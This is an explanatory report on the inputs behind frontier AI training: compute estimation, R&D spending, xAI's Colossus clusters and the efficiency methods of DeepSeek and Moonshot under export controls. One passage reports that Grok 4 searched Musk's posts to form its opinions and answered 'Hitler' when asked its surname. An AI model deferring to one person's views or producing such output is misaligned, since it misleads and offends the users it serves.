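# What determines whether a new entrant can train a frontier AI model

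## What a frontier model is and what training one requires

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model at the frontier in early 2025 is well behind it now. Nearly all frontier models are large language models, which have billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters little by little until the model predicts text well, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Further training enables the model to answer questions, write software and work through long tasks.

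In late 2026, the three leading labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models. Many other organisations want to join them, including start-ups, large technology companies such as Meta, and national champions, which are developers that a government supports so that the country has a strong model of its own. When one of these newcomers falls short, observers blame a lack of skilled researchers, good data, money, access to chips, or engineers who can make thousands of chips work as one machine. Working out which explanation fits which case takes some groundwork, because people mean different things by success and because the cost of a training run is a poor guide to the cost of learning how to do one.

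### Three meanings of catching up

The hardest goal is to match the leading labs' best closed models. The labs sell access to these models but don't release their parameters.

Matching the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, is easier than matching the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot leads the open-weight group with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points on version 4.3.2 of the firm's Intelligence Index, a combined score from ten tests, and ranks it fourth of 215 models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points below the top closed models.

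The length of that gap depends heavily on how it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days an open-weight model took to reach a score that a closed model had already posted. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, most likely because developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, to questions they have seen. Three months is probably the estimate most favorable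 to open-weight models.

The third goal is to build a sound model from scratch. The developer starts from random parameters, does its own pretraining (the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text) and ends with a model about as good as others of its size. There seems to be no ranking of developers by this measure, but one strong candidate for the top is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. It beat the best open models of its scale on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), although its developers also used some distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. There are many competitors. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, covers ten open-weight designs from January and February 2026. One of them, the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, came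 from Arcee AI, an American start-up that Raschka had not noticed before.

Confusing these goals leads people to judge new entrants too harshly or too generously. A competent team can build a sound model that is still a year behind the leading labs, which looks like failure to anyone who expected a rival to OpenAI. A company can also get high scores by downloading and tuning someone else's model, without showing that it can pretrain one.

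### The stages of building a model

Developers repeat the steps of data preparation, design, training and testing many times, though textbooks present them as a single sequence. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes teams that train, evaluate and retrain a model until it meets the specification, or train several versions and keep the best one.

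**Data.** Developers gather text, code and images, then remove duplicates, spam and junk. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text. By August 2025 the makers of open-weight models used around twenty times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla scaling laws, a well-known 2022 rule, would recommend. Preparing the data takes filtering software that runs at enormous scale and people who can tell a good mixture from a bad one, usually by training small models on each mixture and comparing them. As Casper and colleagues point out, machine-written data costs little money but takes a lot of compute (calculation, or the chips that supply it), while human-written data is expensive and takes none.

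**Architecture trials.** The team then settles the model's internal design. A big choice is whether to use a mixture of experts, a design that divides the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called the active parameters. Researchers test each idea in small runs and then in larger ones, because a trick that helps a small model may not help a big one. Some ideas help more in bigger runs, and Epoch AI gives the Transformer, the basic design of today's language models, as an example. Experience matters a lot at this stage because good researchers know which trials to skip. It is also expensive. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

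**Pretraining** is one long job on thousands of linked AI chips. Most developers use GPUs, mainly Nvidia's, but Google trains its models on TPUs, chips of its own design, and Anthropic relies heavily on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, Meta ran 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, and the installation needed about 27 megawatts of power capacity. Most of the intellectual work is done before the run starts. The run itself takes money, chips, electricity and systems engineering. Software has to split the model and the data across the machines, keep the machines supplied with data, and recover when hardware breaks. Adding chips shortens the job only up to a point, because the chips process tokens in parallel batches, and beyond a certain batch size each extra token adds less and less to what the model learns.

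**Post-training** makes the pretrained model useful. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever produced the good scores. This requires large collections of tasks that software can score and a lot of chip time, because the model has to generate every attempt. Distillation can save part of the effort, but Epoch AI expects that developers with little compute will still have to build these collections and run the training themselves.

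Evaluating a model usually takes fewer chips than training it, but it requires good judgement and, ideally, test questions that nobody outside the team has seen. A team that relies on public benchmarks to guide its work can spend months raising its scores while barely improving the model in other ways.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Analysts count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. Developers of closed models rarely publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it, and some laws now apply only above a compute threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out two methods in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. For a language model the first comes down to this:

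FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token twice if the model reads it twice. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

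The other method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = G × t × P × u

G is the number of chips, t the length of the run in seconds, P the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and u the share of that peak the run achieves. The share is below 1 because chips wait for data, for memory and for one another. Sevilla and colleagues suggest assuming 30% for language models when no better estimate is available, which is often the case. In a study of what drives the growth in training compute, Epoch AI had estimates of u for only 22 models.

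Training Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. All 405 billion parameters are active for every token, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Each token therefore required about 2.4 trillion operations, so the total implies about 16 trillion training tokens. The run used 16,000 chips for 72 days. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, they could have performed at most about 10^26 operations, so the run achieved about 40% of peak, which is a good rate.

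Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure for Llama. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts with only 37 billion active parameters. The same arithmetic gives at most 18 trillion training tokens, close to the figure for Llama, so nearly all of the tenfold reduction in compute came from having fewer active parameters.

To convert FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the FLOP by P × u × 3,600 to get chip-hours, then multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Llama's run took nearly 28 million chip-hours, so at those prices it would have cost roughly $40 million to $80 million. The formula is least reliable for reinforcement learning, where chips run much further below their peak and nobody outside the company knows by how much.

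### Most of the compute goes to experiments

A figure like $80 million covers only the final run, which produces the released model, and leaves out architecture trials, data tests, failed runs and models that never shipped. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research compute spending that went to final runs at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that final runs took 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those figures with their own estimates of what each company's released models cost, allowing a quarter's delay between spending and release. By their estimate, final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

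The margins of error are wide. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is largely a guess. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Even so, three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, all spent most of their research compute on something other than training the models they released. A newcomer that budgets only for the final run is likely to underestimate its compute bill by a factor of four to ten.

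Latecomers might need fewer experiments, and so could put more of their compute into final runs, because the leading labs have already found out what works and their ideas leak through papers, rumours and staff who change jobs. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits that explanation, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right with three data points. Epoch AI adds that even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with them, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

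### What it costs in 2026, and how long it takes

*The price of the frontier* (Poleg), which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive single run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. The largest run with a public estimate in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI), more than twelve times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The leading labs have very likely passed it since, because training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026), the source for that rate, reports that the cost grows about 3.5-fold a year. If final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of research compute, a developer with a $500 million run would spend roughly $2 billion to $5 billion on research compute, including that run.

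The leading labs' total budgets are much larger than that because they also need chips to serve customers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion. It also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

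Clusters have grown to match, as measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The largest single site held 100,000 in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Developers have also lengthened their training runs, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027.

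Money does not turn into chips at once. Epoch AI has estimated the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, at different levels of spending on compute:

| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
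| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip plant substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A data center that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, currently takes an average of 2.1 years to build, and each tenfold increase in power adds roughly a year. There are outliers in both directions. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, while Meta's planned Hyperion site was on course to take four to five years.

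In the top row of the table, a thousand rented H100s running for two months supply on the order of 10^24 FLOP, about the same order of magnitude as the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. A developer with some tens of millions of dollars and the right people can therefore build a sound model from scratch, at least as far as the final training run goes. Matching the best closed models takes the compute listed several rows further down, and a developer has to commit billions of dollars to it years before learning whether the model is any good.

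However, a newcomer can rent chips instead of buying them. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A newcomer can also borrow some of the money if lenders have confidence in it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion build-out in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Lenders might not do the same for a company without Anthropic's customers.

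### A test for bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the input that limits the result, so more of it would help a lot and more of the others would help little. Nobody trains the same model twice with one input changed, so the evidence must come from newcomers' histories. An input looks like the bottleneck if a newcomer stalled without it despite having the others, or improved after gaining it while the others stayed roughly the same.

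Whether a developer is stalling should be judged relative to the frontier. Training compute at the top is growing fivefold a year, so a developer can improve every one of its models and still fall behind. The fair measure is the lag in months, or the gap on a single version of the Intelligence Index, since scores from different versions are not comparable. A chip bottleneck also depends on the developer's goal. A thousand chips may be plenty to train a sound model but far too few to rival Anthropic.

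Money needs separate treatment because it buys the other inputs. It is the bottleneck when chips are for sale but the newcomer cannot afford them. If the newcomer has the money but export controls or a long queue stop it from buying chips, or researchers turn down a generous offer, the bottleneck is access to those inputs.

When a large funding round pays for chips and new staff in the same quarter, it is hard to tell which of them made the next model better. Timing sometimes helps. New researchers may start within weeks, whereas a new data centre takes a year or two, so if the models improve before the data centre opens, its chips are not the reason. The bottleneck can also shift, since a company that gets enough chips may then find that it lacks the engineers to run them. Founders' claims about their own bottleneck deserve some scepticism, because a shortage of chips is more comfortable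 to admit than a shortage of talent, and more useful to cite when seeking government subsidies.

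## xAI: money and a fast-built computer cluster

SpaceX founder Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, at least two years after any of today's leading labs was founded. By July 2025 its Grok 4 model had the highest score on the Intelligence Index. xAI then fell back, although few newcomers have had anything like its money and chips, which suggests that those two inputs are not enough to keep a lab at the top. It recovered in the summer of 2026, and by then it was renting a large part of its hardware to its competitors.

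### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

xAI wanted 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs on one site for its next models, about six times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. Musk first heard that building a data centre would take 18 to 24 months, according to the Wikipedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*. He looked for an empty building instead and found a factory in Memphis, Tennessee, that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020. In the summer of 2024, xAI leased the factory and installed the 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, naming the cluster Colossus.

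That figure comes from the people who did the work. Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* repeats it in a tour sponsored by Supermicro, which supplied servers alongside Dell. The methods were fairly ordinary. Supermicro assembles its racks in San Jose and ships them ready to plug in, its chief executive, Charles Liang, told a conference (Fortune, 2025). *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, by the hardware vendor Introl, reports that crews worked on the building, power, cooling and computers in parallel. Training started only 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to *The Race for the Warm Shell*, on Ambition Capital's investors' blog. xAI then needed roughly 92 more days to double the cluster to about 200,000 GPUs, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*.

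Electricity was the harder problem. The factory came with 15 megawatts, and the Memphis utility estimated that the first 100,000 chips would need up to 150. xAI trucked in 35 mobile gas turbines and generated its own power instead of waiting for a bigger grid connection.

The company repeated the method at a second site, Colossus 2, which came online in 91 days, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), a report on SpaceX's stock market filing. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts. The figures probably differ because SemiAnalysis used an earlier start date or a later end date. Its figure is more useful because it also reports that similar sites took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI around 15 months. By that measure, xAI builds about two and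 a half times as fast as experienced rivals. Ambition Capital overstates xAI's advantage by claiming that a project like the first Colossus typically takes about four years.

### Who paid, and who breathed the exhaust

SpaceX absorbed xAI in an all-stock merger in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceXAI. The combined company's filings give the first audited figures for its AI spending. Its AI segment, which also includes the social network X, had capital expenditures of $12.7 billion in 2025 (*SpaceX Files Its S-1*, 2026), compared with $8.0 billion for the rocket and satellite businesses together. The segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year on revenue of $3.2 billion. Its capital expenditures were $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Morningstar, *SpaceX's IPO filing*) and $16.4 billion in the third (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue,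 $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

Very few founders could sustain such losses. Musk could offset some of them with earnings from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, which made $7.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2025. He could then list the whole company on the stock market. SpaceX planned to raise up to $75 billion at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. SpaceX already had $29.1 billion of debt. An independent start-up with the same losses would have had to persuade new investors to fund it every few months.

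xAI's gas turbines expose people who live nearby to nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. In the United States, a large permanent installation normally needs an air permit before it can run. For Colossus 2, xAI put 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. Ambition Capital reports that the company kept them on trailers so that they would count as temporary mobile equipment and avoid the permit rules for stationary sources. The first cluster, in Memphis, had already caused alarm by September 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that city officials had agreed to it hastily and that the utility estimated cooling would take up to a million gallons of water a day. The Decoder expects more such conflicts because the filing includes further spending on turbines.

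xAI built its cluster quickly partly because of good planning and good suppliers, which other newcomers could copy. It also saved time by running turbines without the review that a permit would have required, which newcomers could do only where the authorities tolerate it.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4 a score of 73, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a post that Ben's Bites' *Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces. The firm noted that this was a first for xAI, so Grok 3 had not led the index. The scores of 73 and 70 are on an older version of the index than those for 2026.

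The lead took a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If 200,000 H100s each peak at about 10^15 operations a second and reach 30% of that, together they perform 6 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run would have occupied the entire cluster for a little over three months. Three months on the original 100,000 chips would have provided about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 3's training compute was probably between these two totals.

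Epoch AI remarked in passing in April 2026 that both models were probably inefficient for their size, meaning that better developers would have got more out of the same compute. It gave no calculation. The closest available check is Epoch's speculative estimate that OpenAI used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute, to train o1, a reasoning model released in 2024. But o1 was older and weaker than Grok 4. OpenAI's o3 would be a fairer comparison, but its training compute isn't public. Epoch's remark is an informed judgement, and later events at xAI make it more plausible.

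Grok 4 also had problems that a larger training run would not have fixed. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes how users found on launch day that the model searched X for Musk's own statements when asked its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. When users later asked only for its surname, the model consistently answered "Hitler". These faults point to hurried post-training and testing.

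### Falling behind and catching up in 2026

In November 2025 Musk announced Grok 5, a model with 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. xAI still had not released it by early December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

During the delay, many of the people who knew how to train the models left. *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that eight co-founders were among those who left, and that by mid-May the pretraining team had fewer than five members, down from more than twenty a year earlier. The coding project went through at least four leaders in a few months, and staff accidentally deleted important training data. The damage may be smaller than the headcount suggests, since Musk said in April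 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, and engineers from elsewhere in SpaceX had begun to help. Still, even five people would be a tiny pretraining team for a developer with hundreds of thousands of chips.

虎嗅网 also describes a months-long distillation project in which xAI trained its coding model directly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic cut off access, xAI engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary, most recently in mid-May. Distillation usually appeals to developers who are short of compute. xAI had enough compute, so it presumably lacked something else, most likely good coding data and the people to produce it.

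The models then improved quickly. In early June only two labs had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index, and on July 8 Grok 4.5 scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). It was five points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three behind Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a week later. Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Anthropic models at 62 and 63. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) puts the gain over Grok 4.3 at 23 points. It also implies a score of 56 for Grok 4.5, two more than in July, so the index probably changed in between.

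One change was the involvement of Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool. Grok 4.5 was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor's help (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, with a $10 billion fee if it didn't, and has since completed the purchase. Cursor had engineers who understood coding models and, presumably, a lot of evidence about how programmers use them. Grok 4.6 came only a month after Grok 4.5 at the same headline price, which looks more like extra post-training than a new pretraining run. Colossus 2 was also growing, so more chips may explain some of the improvement, but xAI had plenty of chips while it was falling behind.

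The recovery only partly held. Grok 4.7, released in September, had a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run. By SpaceXAI's own figures in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), it scored 38.0% on a test of multi-hour terminal work, against 57.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but beat GPT-5.6 Sol on several other tests. On November 10 a user asked Musk whether the next version, Grok 4.8, could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He said no, called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, and predicted that Grok 5 would surpass it in perhaps two or three months.

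### Renting Colossus to Anthropic and Google

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the first Colossus for $1.25 billion a month. It badly needed the capacity; *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how it had begun to limit subscribers' usage at peak hours. In June Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. That is roughly $11 per chip-hour, several times the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assume for training runs, though Google's price includes other equipment and the chips are probably newer.

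SpaceX rented out the first Colossus for a technical reason, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, and 凤凰网 (2026), *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光*. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses at once, but the first Colossus is more than 10 miles from the other two, and the links between them ran over ageing network equipment and were too slow. It also holds several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites use mostly one. In a synchronised training run the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones, so adding the first Colossus would have slowed the other two. SpaceX decided that renting it out was worth more than fixing it. The speed at which xAI built the cluster may have contributed to the problem, since it kept adding whatever chips it could get, but the reports don't establish that.

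At the published rate, Anthropic's rent would make up about half of the AI segment's revenue, which reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculates that such rents repay SpaceX's investment in under a month, using a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an early draft of the filing. That cost almost certainly leaves out the chips. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, cites Epoch AI's model of the whole Memphis campus, which has 670,000 AI chips, 1.29 gigawatts of power and a cost of $48.7 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. The rental business may well be profitable, but an investment that large takes years to recover.

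Anthropic's agreements now cover about 325,000 GPUs, roughly half the number of chips on the Memphis campus in September. Some of them are in Colossus 2, where SpaceXAI is training Grok 5. Musk says SpaceX can end the deal, with notice, if it runs too short of compute itself. For now, the rentals instead put pressure on SpaceX's own engineers. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk warned them that wasting GPUs is a firing offence, because Anthropic and Google pay billions for the same capacity. This rule could easily discourage the experiments a lab needs, many of which fail.

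The strongest evidence about xAI's bottleneck may be its software rewrite. Musk said in December that SpaceX's engineers had spent six to eight months on a from-scratch rewrite, in C and C++, of the software for training, reinforcement learning and running the models, with help from people who had worked on Starlink and Starship. Companies don't usually replace software that makes good use of their chips. Money and hardware took xAI to the top of the index in 2025, but they did not keep its researchers from leaving or give it an efficient training system. xAI could succeed despite those weaknesses because it had chips to spare, but a newcomer with a tenth of the hardware could not.

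## DeepSeek and Moonshot: strong models on limited chips

xAI had more chips than it could use well. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the best-known Chinese newcomers, have worked with far fewer, because American export controls stop them from buying most of what xAI bought. Their models have still stayed within months of the leading labs' best. DeepSeek is an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, and has lived largely on its profits. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that venture capitalists have backed since 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the chip ban was. Founders like to say this sort of thing, but DeepSeek's engineering supports it, since some of it makes sense only for a team working around one weakness in one chip.

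### What the export controls restrict

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules limited a chip's speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China that stayed within those limits, such as the H800, an H100 with slower links. A year later Washington banned the H800 too, and Nvidia offered the much slower H20. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

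In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, loosened the policy further with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters may now apply for licences, reviewed case by case, to sell China the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia's newer chips remain off limits. The bureau requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the H200s first, and the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers. According to the law firm Fenwick, the buyer also must not share the weights of models trained on the chips with users who have not been disclosed to the bureau. Read literally, that condition is hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

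Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The first arrived in August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had also been holding up the chips because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, so part of China's shortage is Beijing's own doing. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were still in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have roughly four-fifths of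 the computing power of the world's largest AI site in May 2026.

Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. For years the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a company in China could legally train a model in a Malaysian data centre, for example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in May that exporters need a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates, although existing data centres could keep running. A broader rule followed on November 16. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). They also have to check who directly or indirectly owns those customers, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of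 AI chips abroad* (2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, and companies with pending sales have 90 days to get them. It is too early to say how much rented compute these rules will cut off.

Some chips reach China illegally. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on December 3 that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). US and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, on suspicion of diverting chips.

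Chinese labs can also use domestic chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the post-training of DeepSeek's latest models on Ascend machines, so Huawei's hardware can handle at least that stage for very large models. Pretraining is harder because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made the company famous, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. According to its December 2024 technical report, V3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In SemiAnalysis's average of four benchmarks, V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier.

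Most of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. A typical layer of V3 contains 256 small expert networks, plus one that every token passes through. A router picks eight of the 256 for each token. Training V3 therefore cost DeepSeek roughly as much as training a 37-billion-parameter model, but V3 can store far more knowledge than a model of that size.

The experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly travel between chips, and the H800 was limited by its slow links. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, scheduled the traffic to overlap with calculation, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. A team with unrestricted H100s would have had much less reason to do this.

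DeepSeek's latent attention saves memory. To write each token, a model needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Software keeps these lists in the chip's fast memory, where they take up more space as the text gets longer. Latent attention instead stores one short, compressed list per token, from which the model rebuilds both. Each layer of V3 keeps 576 numbers per token, where standard attention of the same dimensions would keep 32,768. Other developers shrink these lists in simpler ways, so DeepSeek's advantage over rivals is smaller than that ratio. The method helps most when the model is generating text, so it lowers the cost of serving customers and of reinforcement learning.

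DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number takes and roughly doubles the chip's speed, but rounding errors can build up and spoil a run. To limit them, DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small blocks and added up the results at higher precision. In its tests, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. DeepSeek never had to restart the full run from an earlier checkpoint.

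R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with a long course of reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and software scores every one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. The training method, called GRPO, then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

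Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The usual method at the time also trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a half-finished answer would turn out. GRPO saves that compute by using the group average instead. A trial version, R1-Zero, learned this way alone, without examples of good reasoning. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. R1-Zero's answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek started R1's training with a small set of well-written solutions, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers.

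### What the $5.6 million covered

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours. Nearly all the rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and only about 5,000 went to post-training. Llama 3.1 405B had taken ten times as many chip-hours as V3.

Many investors read the figure as the price of building a frontier model, and on January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that DeepSeek had said plainly that the figure left out earlier research and ablations (trial runs that change one component to see what it contributes). It also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips, and it could not include R1's reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek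 later priced at a further $294,000. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as the runs that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $60 million on the compute behind V3. That is still little by American standards, but a newcomer could not have repeated the work with $6 million.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V4, its main release of 2026, in April. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion (13 billion active). Both handle texts of a million tokens. V4 mixes two kinds of attention. One compresses the stored lists of neighbouring tokens and looks up only the relevant ones. The other compresses the lists much more and looks up all of them. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much calculation per token and 10% as much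 stored memory as its predecessor, V3.2, despite having more active parameters. V4 also reduces the experts' weights to 4 bits.

For post-training, DeepSeek built separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained one model to imitate them all. That model writes its own text, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the specialist's. This kind of distillation needs the full probabilities of the model being imitated. DeepSeek has these for its own models, but an outsider generally cannot get them from a closed model.

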